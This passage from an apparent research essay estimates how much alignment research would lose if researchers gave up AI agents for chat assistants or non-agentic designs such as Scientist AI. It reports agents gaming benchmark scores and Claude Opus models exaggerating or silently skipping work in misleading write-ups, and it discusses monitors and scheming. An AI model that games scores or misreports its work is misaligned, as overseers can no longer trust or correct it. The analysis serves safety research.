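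Four agents first surveyed the literature on each problem. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Read the survey and the results so far, and choose a training method.
2. Describe the method in a short paper and submit the code. AI monitors check that the two match, and that the method uses no test data and no answers from a stronger model.
3. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
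4. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result for the other agents.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so agents had to improve on every benchmark at once. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, while a method that closes 60% on all three scores 60%, even though both have an ordinary average of 60%.

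The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly persisted in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke bad behavior. In both Anthropic studies, some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

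The fixes seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. A longer version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one drop could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten cases fell.

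The agents also depended on people to choose good benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) with only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed the gap by 2.0% and widened it by 11.9%. People found and checked several different tests by hand, and an agent would have saved little of that work.

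In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten problems at once in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It could only create training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the April result on Sonnet 4, but it covers only these ten problems, and the score came from Petri audits that Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for.

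### The comparison with safety researchers

For seven of the ten problems, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up their proposal, but the idea had to be their own. The research team then implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times.

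The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of those problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher. Excluding GPUs, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's eight hours.

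Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people never saw any results and could not revise their ideas. An idea with one badly chosen setting might have scored well on a second try. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The true bias is probably smaller, because the methods were not equally good.

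The size of the agents' advantage on deception depends on whether average or best results are compared. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while ideas from six researchers closed 20% on average. It also reports that the best agent method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Whether that means 20% or 20 percentage points, the best human proposal must have closed more than 60% of the gap.

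### Better ideas or more attempts

The best human and agent methods for reducing deception both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. They differed in details such as which examples to concentrate on. The agents, unlike the researcher, could adjust those details after seeing results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether human ideas would help agents by comparing 30 new runs, each started from one human proposal, with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In another test on jailbreaks, teams that received five different human ideas, one per agent, began with more varied methods than teams that shared one. That variety was gone after about 20 methods, and neither kind of team did better than teams with no human idea.

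This suggests the agents gained more from testing and revising methods than from the idea they started with. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since every team had read the same survey of published work and could drop the human proposal if something else did better. The survey seemed to help. In single runs on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with it and 20.7% without it.

More attempts also didn't make up for the wrong kind of method. Four further runs on sycophancy, each with at least 150 proposed methods, differed in the types of training the agents could use:

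| Training the agents could use | Highest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
| Imitating example answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitating answers, plus matching the probabilities of a copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

The agents in the first row proposed more methods than those in any other run but did worst. The type of training that helped most was already in the literature, where a researcher or a chat assistant could also have found it. The table has only one run of each kind, but the differences between its top and bottom are large.

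In the April study, a little human guidance did help. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR of less than 0.7, just under three times the human baseline. The directions were probably more useful in that study because the agents did not start from a shared survey of the literature. Writing them takes a few minutes, so researchers could still provide them if restricted to chat.

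In early tests for the same study, Claude wrote a large set of specific ideas in advance, and agents that worked from them made much less progress. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

### The comparison neither study made

Neither study gave researchers a chat assistant along with the same time and computing power as the agents. In the study of ten failures, the comparison between agents and people also varied who came up with the ideas, who ran the experiments and how many attempts each side got. If the people had been able to run experiments with help from a chat assistant, their results would probably have been closer to the agents'.

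The size of the productivity gap depends on how many methods the work requires testing. The agents tested 150 methods in 48 hours and passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. At an even pace, they would have tested about 20 methods by then. Suppose that choosing and checking the benchmarks takes a researcher 80 hours, and that each method takes another half hour of the researcher's time with a chat assistant and none with agents. Testing 20 methods would then take the researcher 90 hours with chat and 80 with agents, a productivity gap of about 1.1. Testing 150 would take 155 hours with chat and still 80 with agents, a gap of about 1.9.

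The later attempts may not have been worth much. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran Petri audits on four methods for deception and four for prompt injection, ranging from the lowest-ranked to the winner. In these audits, 10 is the worst score.

| Problem | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | Middle-ranked method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

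The middle-ranked methods did nearly as well as the winners. If that holds more widely, agents used many of their attempts to raise benchmark scores without making the model much safer, and a researcher who tested far fewer methods would lose little. But agents build on earlier results, so the first 20 methods they try may be worse than those in the middle of the final ranking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat the question as open, because two problems are too few to settle it.

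The agents' advantage would also shrink if each experiment took longer. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so nobody could test 150 fixes for them in a weekend.

### Alignment work without a score

Much alignment research has no benchmark to improve on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes tasks by how well people can judge the results. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people can judge some of them reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Human judgment is systematically flawed on others, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

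One such task is deciding what an honesty test shows about how a model will behave once people rely on it. Another is combining many results into one judgment about whether a model is safe. Suppose the initial chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals is 50%, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they show nothing if it is wrong, the chance is still about 5%. Treating the papers as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of about 50, even if each paper were correct within its own scope.

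Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect agents' mistakes on these tasks to be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those reviewers miss. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and copies of one model are likely to share the same errors. The paper argues this about automated research in general and doesn't measure it. Most of the argument also applies to chat assistants, since they can run on the same models. Restricting researchers to chat would mainly reduce the amount of work to review and make a person handle each step. That would give the person more chances to notice mistakes, but wouldn't help them judge questions they find hard.

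No experiment seems to have compared chat assistants with agents on conceptual alignment work. The nearest evidence from 2026 is researchers' own experience. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often exaggerated what they had done on large tasks that were hard to check. Asked to reproduce a published result and test some variations, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted it had not. AI reviewers often missed such problems because the agents' write-ups misled them.

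Greenblatt expects these problems to be much less common when a person works closely with the AI on ordinary software tasks. That could favor chat assistants, which keep the person involved at every step, but interactive agents also allow close supervision. Ordinary software is also easier to check, so the better results might come from the type of task rather than the supervision. On conceptual and writing tasks, Greenblatt found that the models barely seemed to try. A chat assistant built on the same model would probably have the same weakness, as the poor results for chat assistants on TASTE suggest. The gap between chat and agents could then be close to 1 because neither helps much.

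The speedup from agents can also shrink within a single project when results become harder to measure. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a project on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network's weights into parts that people can understand. The team had been testing many small changes on toy models, in runs of less than an hour, and the author expected better agent tools to make this work 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Two months later, the team had moved to real models, where runs took more than three hours and results were less clear, and the author lowered the estimate for the project to 1.5 to 2 times.

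These forecasts estimate uplift, not the productivity gap, and come from one person, who at the time expected agents to go off track after a few rounds of experiments. Another researcher replied that better infrastructure and search methods would speed up such work more than handing it to agents would. A chat assistant could help build both, so researchers would still get some of the gain if agents were restricted.

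Even if agents don't help with conceptual questions directly, they can give researchers more time for them. Wen and colleagues give this as a reason to automate well-defined problems, and found that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising the solutions would have. If a researcher who works 40 hours a week spends 20 of them on scored problems with a chat assistant, and could supervise agents on the same problems in 10, using agents would leave 30 hours for everything else instead of 20. Restricting agents would therefore also reduce conceptual work somewhat, unless the agents' results raise so many hard questions that reviewing them takes up the hours saved.

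## Estimating what a non-agentic restriction would cost alignment research

How much alignment research would lose by giving up agents depends on what researchers would use instead. Proposals for safer research tools range from an AI that only estimates probabilities to one that directs a separate agent, so some would leave researchers with much more work to do by hand than others.

### Proposals for research without agents

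The most developed proposal is Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control. Scientist AI would therefore be intelligent but have no goals, and would only answer questions. One component would generate theories about what caused the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

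Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to speed up science in general, and also research into whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence. The work would follow a cycle:

1. Scientist AI weighs the theories that fit the data so far.
2. It proposes experiments that are likely to distinguish between them.
3. People carry out or simulate the experiments.
4. The results join the data, and the cycle starts again.

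Scientist AI would favor experiments with high information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories. Suppose a model has stopped giving harmful answers, and it is equally likely that it learned to refuse or that it learned to recognise tests. An experiment that would settle which of these happened has an information gain of one bit, while one that would turn out the same way in both cases has none. Choosing between such experiments takes judgment but no action. In this cycle people still run the experiments, so researchers would have to do without the kind of help that agents are best at.

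A later version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), leaves more room for automation. It separates the Predictor, which answers questions, from any software that acts. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it should not favor one effect over another. If a project needs some agency, developers would put it in separate code that people can audit. The Predictor would estimate the risk of harm from each proposed action, and the code would block actions that are too risky. However, the mathematical safety argument covers only the Predictor, not the agents people might build around it.

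Nobody yet knows how much a Scientist AI would help researchers. In July, LawZero (2026), which is developing it, announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the AI's core components at scale.

In cyborgism, an approach that some alignment researchers proposed in 2023, a person supplies the goals and judgment, and an existing language model supplies text and ideas. One tool, Loom, shows many possible continuations of a text as a tree, and the researcher prunes the bad branches and extends the promising ones. Supporters worry that work on autonomous research assistants would also bring dangerous agents closer. But because the person takes part in every step, cyborgism can't save much time on steps that need little thought.

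### The case that research needs action and feedback

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern expects AIs that only advise people to lose out to agents, partly because people are slow. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that don't get faster limit how fast a whole process can go. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the system's speed. As AI gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and users have more reason to remove that person.

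Gwern also argues that AIs learn and reason better when they can choose what to look at next. A medical trial that analyses its data as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. An AI that chooses its own data, tools and experiments has a similar advantage. It can also decline to act and answer the question, so in principle the ability to act never makes it less capable.

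The argument about feedback supports showing an AI the results of experiments more than it supports letting the AI run them. The advising models in TasteVal did well with only written reports of the results, which a person could also supply.

However, Gwern's argument also applies to training. Developers train today's leading models partly by rewarding successful actions, but they wouldn't reward Scientist AI for real-world outcomes. Most of the experiments comparing chat assistants with agents don't measure the effect of this difference in training, because both run on models trained in the usual way. If Scientist AI turned out to be a worse adviser than current chat assistants, researchers would lose more than those experiments suggest.

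The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more concerned with the pace of AI development. AI labour may greatly speed up capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, and safety work may not finish in time if it still depends on "slow, scarce humans". Carlsmith therefore wants AI that can safely do all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan of this kind, but a non-agentic restriction would rule out its first step, which is to have agents write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and to confirm that these agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

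But Carlsmith argues that much research may not require an AI that plans, understands its own situation and has long-term goals, and that only such an AI would scheme. For example, an agent could run a one-hour experiment and stop. If developers could tell which AIs had long-term goals, a rule against those AIs would hinder researchers much less than a rule against AIs using tools.

### Three strengths of restriction

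Under a text-only rule, the AI could explain, suggest and interpret but not write code. Under a person-run rule, it could also write code, but a person would have to run it, as with an ordinary chat assistant. Under an adviser-and-executor rule, a capable AI could not act itself but could direct a separate, weaker agent that can. This isn't strictly a non-agentic restriction, but it still stops the most capable AI from using tools itself.

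The person-run rule has a loophole. A researcher could turn the chat assistant into an agent by running a script that sends each result back to the AI and carries out the reply. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that users could convert Scientist AI in the same way, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and having other software do it. A useful rule would have to forbid such loops while still allowing a script that tries 100 settings overnight and reports the results to a person.

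Pairing an adviser with an executor deliberately creates a loop of this kind. The pair is safer than a single strong agent only if the executor is too weak to do much damage by itself and something checks the adviser's instructions. TasteVal used such a pair, but its executor was a strong coding agent, so its results don't show how well a much weaker executor would do.

### A model of the researcher's time

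A simple model can turn these rules into rough costs. Let *s* be the share of time an activity takes without AI, and *m* how many times faster it becomes with AI. Then

uplift = 1 / Σ(*s*/*m*)

The model assumes that every project needs the same mix of activities and that researchers can spend the hours they save on whatever the next project requires.

This example uses invented inputs to show how the model works. A project would take a researcher 40 hours without AI, and half of that time would go to execution. Agents speed up execution by a factor of 5 and chat assistants by a factor of 1.5. Either tool speeds up the rest of the work by a factor of 1.3.

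| | Without AI | Chat assistant | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 20 hours | 13.3 hours | 4 hours |
| Other work | 20 hours | 15.4 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 28.7 hours | 19.4 hours |
| Uplift | 1 | 1.39 | 2.06 |

The productivity gap is 2.06/1.39, or about 1.48, so researchers who gave up agents would lose about 33% of their output. Even if agents did all the execution instantly, the loss would rise only to 46%, because the researcher would still have 15.4 hours of other work.

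The other two rules need further guesses. Suppose that execution becomes 1.1 times faster when the AI may not write code, and 3 times faster with a weak executor.

| What researchers may use | Speed-up of execution | Uplift | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | 1.1 | 1.19 | 42% |
| Code that a person runs | 1.5 | 1.39 | 33% |
| Adviser with a weaker executor | 3 | 1.81 | 12% |
| Any agent | 5 | 2.06 | 0% |

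With these numbers, most of the loss comes from requiring a person to run the code. Even an executor much slower than the best agents would recover nearly two-thirds of the loss from that requirement.

Better advice could also make up for slower execution. If researchers had to run all the code themselves, Scientist AI or cyborgism would have to speed up the other half of the work by a factor of 3.3, instead of 1.3, to match their output with agents. Such a large speedup might be possible if good advice kept researchers from starting projects that would have failed, but no study has measured gains of that size.

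### When saved hours can't be moved

The model depends heavily on researchers being able to change how they spend their time. In a 40-hour week, they would spend about 8 hours on execution and 32 on everything else with agents, compared with 19 and 21 with a chat assistant. Some teams can't make that change. An engineer who only runs experiments may not be able to take over the interpretation, and few people can do 32 hours of hard thinking in a week.

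A second model holds the hours fixed. Researchers still spend half their time on execution and get more done in it, but they have no extra time to plan experiments or interpret the results. How much the additional experiments are worth then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. With the value of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to software, and equal weights for execution (*m*<sub>1</sub>) and other work (*m*<sub>2</sub>),

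output = [0.5 *m*<sub>1</sub><sup>−3</sup> + 0.5 *m*<sub>2</sub><sup>−3</sup>]<sup>−1/3</sup>

If AI helps only with execution, output is 1.26 with agents and 1.16 with chat, a loss of about 8%. But for a fair comparison with the first model, other work should also become 1.3 times faster, which raises the loss to 15%.

| Can hours move? | Speed-up of other work | Output with agents | Output with chat | Output lost |
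|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.3 | 2.06 | 1.39 | 33% |
| Yes | None | 1.67 | 1.20 | 28% |
| No | 1.3 | 1.63 | 1.39 | 15% |
| No | None | 1.26 | 1.16 | 8% |

The difference comes from whether hours can move between tasks, not from the elasticity. The first model is stricter about substitution, since it assumes that extra experiments can't replace any other work. With an elasticity of 0.25 and hours that can move, the loss would be 36%, slightly more than in the first model. When hours are fixed, agents produce results that nobody has time to use, so the loss from giving them up is small.

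Most alignment researchers are probably closer to the first model. Many work alone or in small groups, where the same person writes the code and interprets the results. Teams can also hire different people over time. But someone who already spends as many hours as they can on difficult questions might use the saved time to run more low-value experiments, as in the second model.

### Where the inputs come from

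The share of time that alignment researchers spend on execution may be the most important input, and there seems to be no good measurement of it. Kwa assumed that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding. Someone who mostly writes arguments about risk would spend far less time on it. The table keeps the other inputs from the worked example. For the model with fixed hours, it uses the execution share as the weight on execution.

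| Share of time on execution | Uplift with agents | Uplift with chat | Loss if hours can move | Loss if hours are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.53 | 1.34 | 12% | 5% |
| 30% | 1.67 | 1.35 | 19% | 8% |
| 50% | 2.06 | 1.39 | 33% | 15% |
| 70% | 2.70 | 1.43 | 47% | 26% |

There is more evidence about speed, but it comes mainly from software. In METR's analysis of its own staff, the median time savings factor on tasks done with an agent was 3.9, a figure METR treats as a soft upper bound. The factor of 5 for agents therefore looks high for early 2026, though agents have improved since. The 1.5 for chat assistants also looks high compared with the uplift of 1.09 in Anthropic's trial, though the engineers in that trial were learning a new library.

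Direct comparisons of agents and chat assistants are more useful than a speedup figure for either alone, because the loss from giving up agents depends mostly on how much faster they are than chat. On most measures, Chen and colleagues and Appelt and Glauben found that people worked roughly 2 to 2.7 times as fast with agents as with chat. The invented speedups of 5 for agents and 1.5 for chat imply a ratio of 3.3. If chat assistants speed up execution 1.5 times, the experimental ratios imply that agents speed it up about 3 to 4 times.

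The speed-up of 1.3 for other work is one of Kwa's illustrative assumptions. TasteVal gives some reason to use the same value for agents and chat assistants. Agents might still help more with this work, for example by searching a large collection of papers and logs. If they sped it up 1.5 times and chat assistants only 1.3 times, the loss in the worked example would rise from 33% to 40%.

With agents at 3 to 4 and execution at 30–50% of the researcher's time, the loss is about 14% to 29% if hours can move, and 7% to 14% if they can't. For an empirical alignment researcher who directs the work, a reasonable estimate is therefore a loss of around 20%, with a range of 7% to 29% from these inputs alone. The true uncertainty is wider because the experiments tested short programming tasks with models from 2025.

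Other evidence gives losses of similar size or larger. The ratio of software releases with agents to releases with autocomplete implies a loss of about 15%. METR's survey suggests a productivity gap of less than 1.5x, or a loss of less than 33%. Kwa's 2.5x uplift would mean a loss of 60% if all of it came from agents. In the worked example, though, the gap would be that large only if the researcher used to spend 87% of their time on execution.

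The range is more likely too low than too high for current agents, because METR thinks developers were already gaining more from AI by early 2026.

### When agents run whole projects

Both models assume that a researcher takes part in every project. If agents can carry out whole projects, output depends on how many agents run at once. Anthropic says researchers' time limits progress on fixing alignment failures, and its agents have already developed fixes for several such failures on their own.

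Suppose a project takes 28.7 hours of a researcher's time with a chat assistant, as in the worked example, and *v* hours with autonomous agents. If there is enough computing power and every project is equally valuable, the share of output lost without agents is

loss = 1 − *v*/28.7

| Researcher's hours per agent project | Projects in a 40-hour week | Output lost without agents |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4 | 2.1 | 33% |
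| 10 | 4 | 65% |
| 2 | 20 | 93% |

As *v* approaches zero, the researcher's hours stop limiting the number of projects, and the loss approaches 100%. Computing power would then set the limit. If a team had enough GPUs for only four projects a week, it would complete four even if each needed just two hours of human time. Researchers with chat assistants would complete 1.4 projects a week, so the loss would be 65%.

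Assuming that every project has equal value favors agents, because copies of one model tend to converge on similar ideas, as they did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. If total value grew only with the square root of the number of projects, the loss would fall from 93% to 74%.

The loss falls much further if agents can complete only projects with a clear score. Suppose alignment depends equally on scored and unscored work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between them, and the amount of unscored work stays the same. Going from 1.4 scored projects a week to 20 would then raise total output by only 26%, and giving up agents would reduce output by 21% instead of 93%. The loss would approach 100% only if agents could do nearly everything alignment needs, including deciding what the results mean.

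### Conceptual work and human checking

Researchers who mainly do conceptual research may lose little. In the worked example, the loss is 6% if execution takes 10% of their time. Carlsmith defines conceptual research as work that nobody can evaluate with experiments or formal proofs, such as developing threat models or judging an overall safety strategy. People have a poor record of settling such questions, and faster experiments don't settle them directly.

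Experiments can still improve the methods people use to judge conceptual work. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI assistance helps those people notice the mistakes. Agents could speed up the work of running hundreds of variations of this experiment. Without agents, conceptual researchers would have to wait longer for better ways to check their arguments, so they could lose more than 6% in the long run.

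The distinction between empirical and conceptual work may also be less sharp than it looks. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual progress too. If so, even empirical researchers spend a lot of time on work that agents don't speed up, and the lower estimates of the execution share are more realistic.

The time needed to check agents' work could reduce the loss further. In the worked example, agents save 9.3 hours per project compared with chat. If their work takes four more hours to check, the loss falls from 33% to 19%, and if it takes 9.3 more hours, the loss disappears. Undetected errors could also reduce the loss. If every chat-assisted result were sound but a third of the agent-assisted results were worthless, researchers would produce about the same amount of sound work with either tool.

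Research done by AI agents will probably need some extra checking. Carlsmith notes that people usually have evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but may lack it for an AI. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has begun to analyse the logs of its own automated research runs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* says the team wants to know how failures depend on the task, the choice of metric and the researcher's involvement. Until someone finds out, careful researchers will have to check many results that turn out to be fine.

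Carlsmith suggests, however, that people could review automated research while it continues and step in only when they find a problem. That would keep most of the speed, but it relies on reviewers noticing mistakes before other work builds on them. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust an AI and lose practice. Less checking would make agents look more productive without making their results more reliable.

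### If capabilities researchers keep their agents

Losing 20% or 33% of alignment output matters more if capabilities research continues at full speed. Capabilities work may also gain more from agents, because much of it has a clear score to improve. In a reply to a reader, Carlsmith calls it "very possible" that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

Suppose that before AI, capabilities researchers spent 70% of their time on execution and alignment researchers spent 50%, and that the speed-ups are the same as in the worked example. The last column shows how much alignment research would be complete by the time capabilities research had advanced by ten years' worth, with both measured in years of work at the pace without AI.

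| Who uses agents | Capabilities uplift | Alignment uplift | Alignment research completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 2.70 | 2.06 | 7.7 years' worth |
| Capabilities researchers only | 2.70 | 1.39 | 5.2 years' worth |
| Neither group | 1.43 | 1.39 | 9.7 years' worth |

If only alignment researchers gave up agents, they would fall much further behind capabilities researchers. If everyone gave them up, alignment researchers would still lose a third of their output per year, but they would get more done before AI reached any given level of capability. They would get more done only because agents help capabilities researchers more than alignment researchers. If agents helped both groups equally, a restriction on everyone would leave their relative progress unchanged. Capabilities research also depends on computing power, so the real differences would probably be smaller than those in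 the table.

A restriction on everyone would be hard to maintain. Gwern expects people who use agents to outcompete those who don't, which gives each company a reason to break the rule. Carlsmith is especially worried about the least cautious developers and expects that norms and laws will have to help restrain them. If a restriction held, ten years' worth of capabilities research would take about 7.0 years instead of 3.7. The extra 3.3 years would be particularly useful for conceptual questions, which agents do little to speed up.
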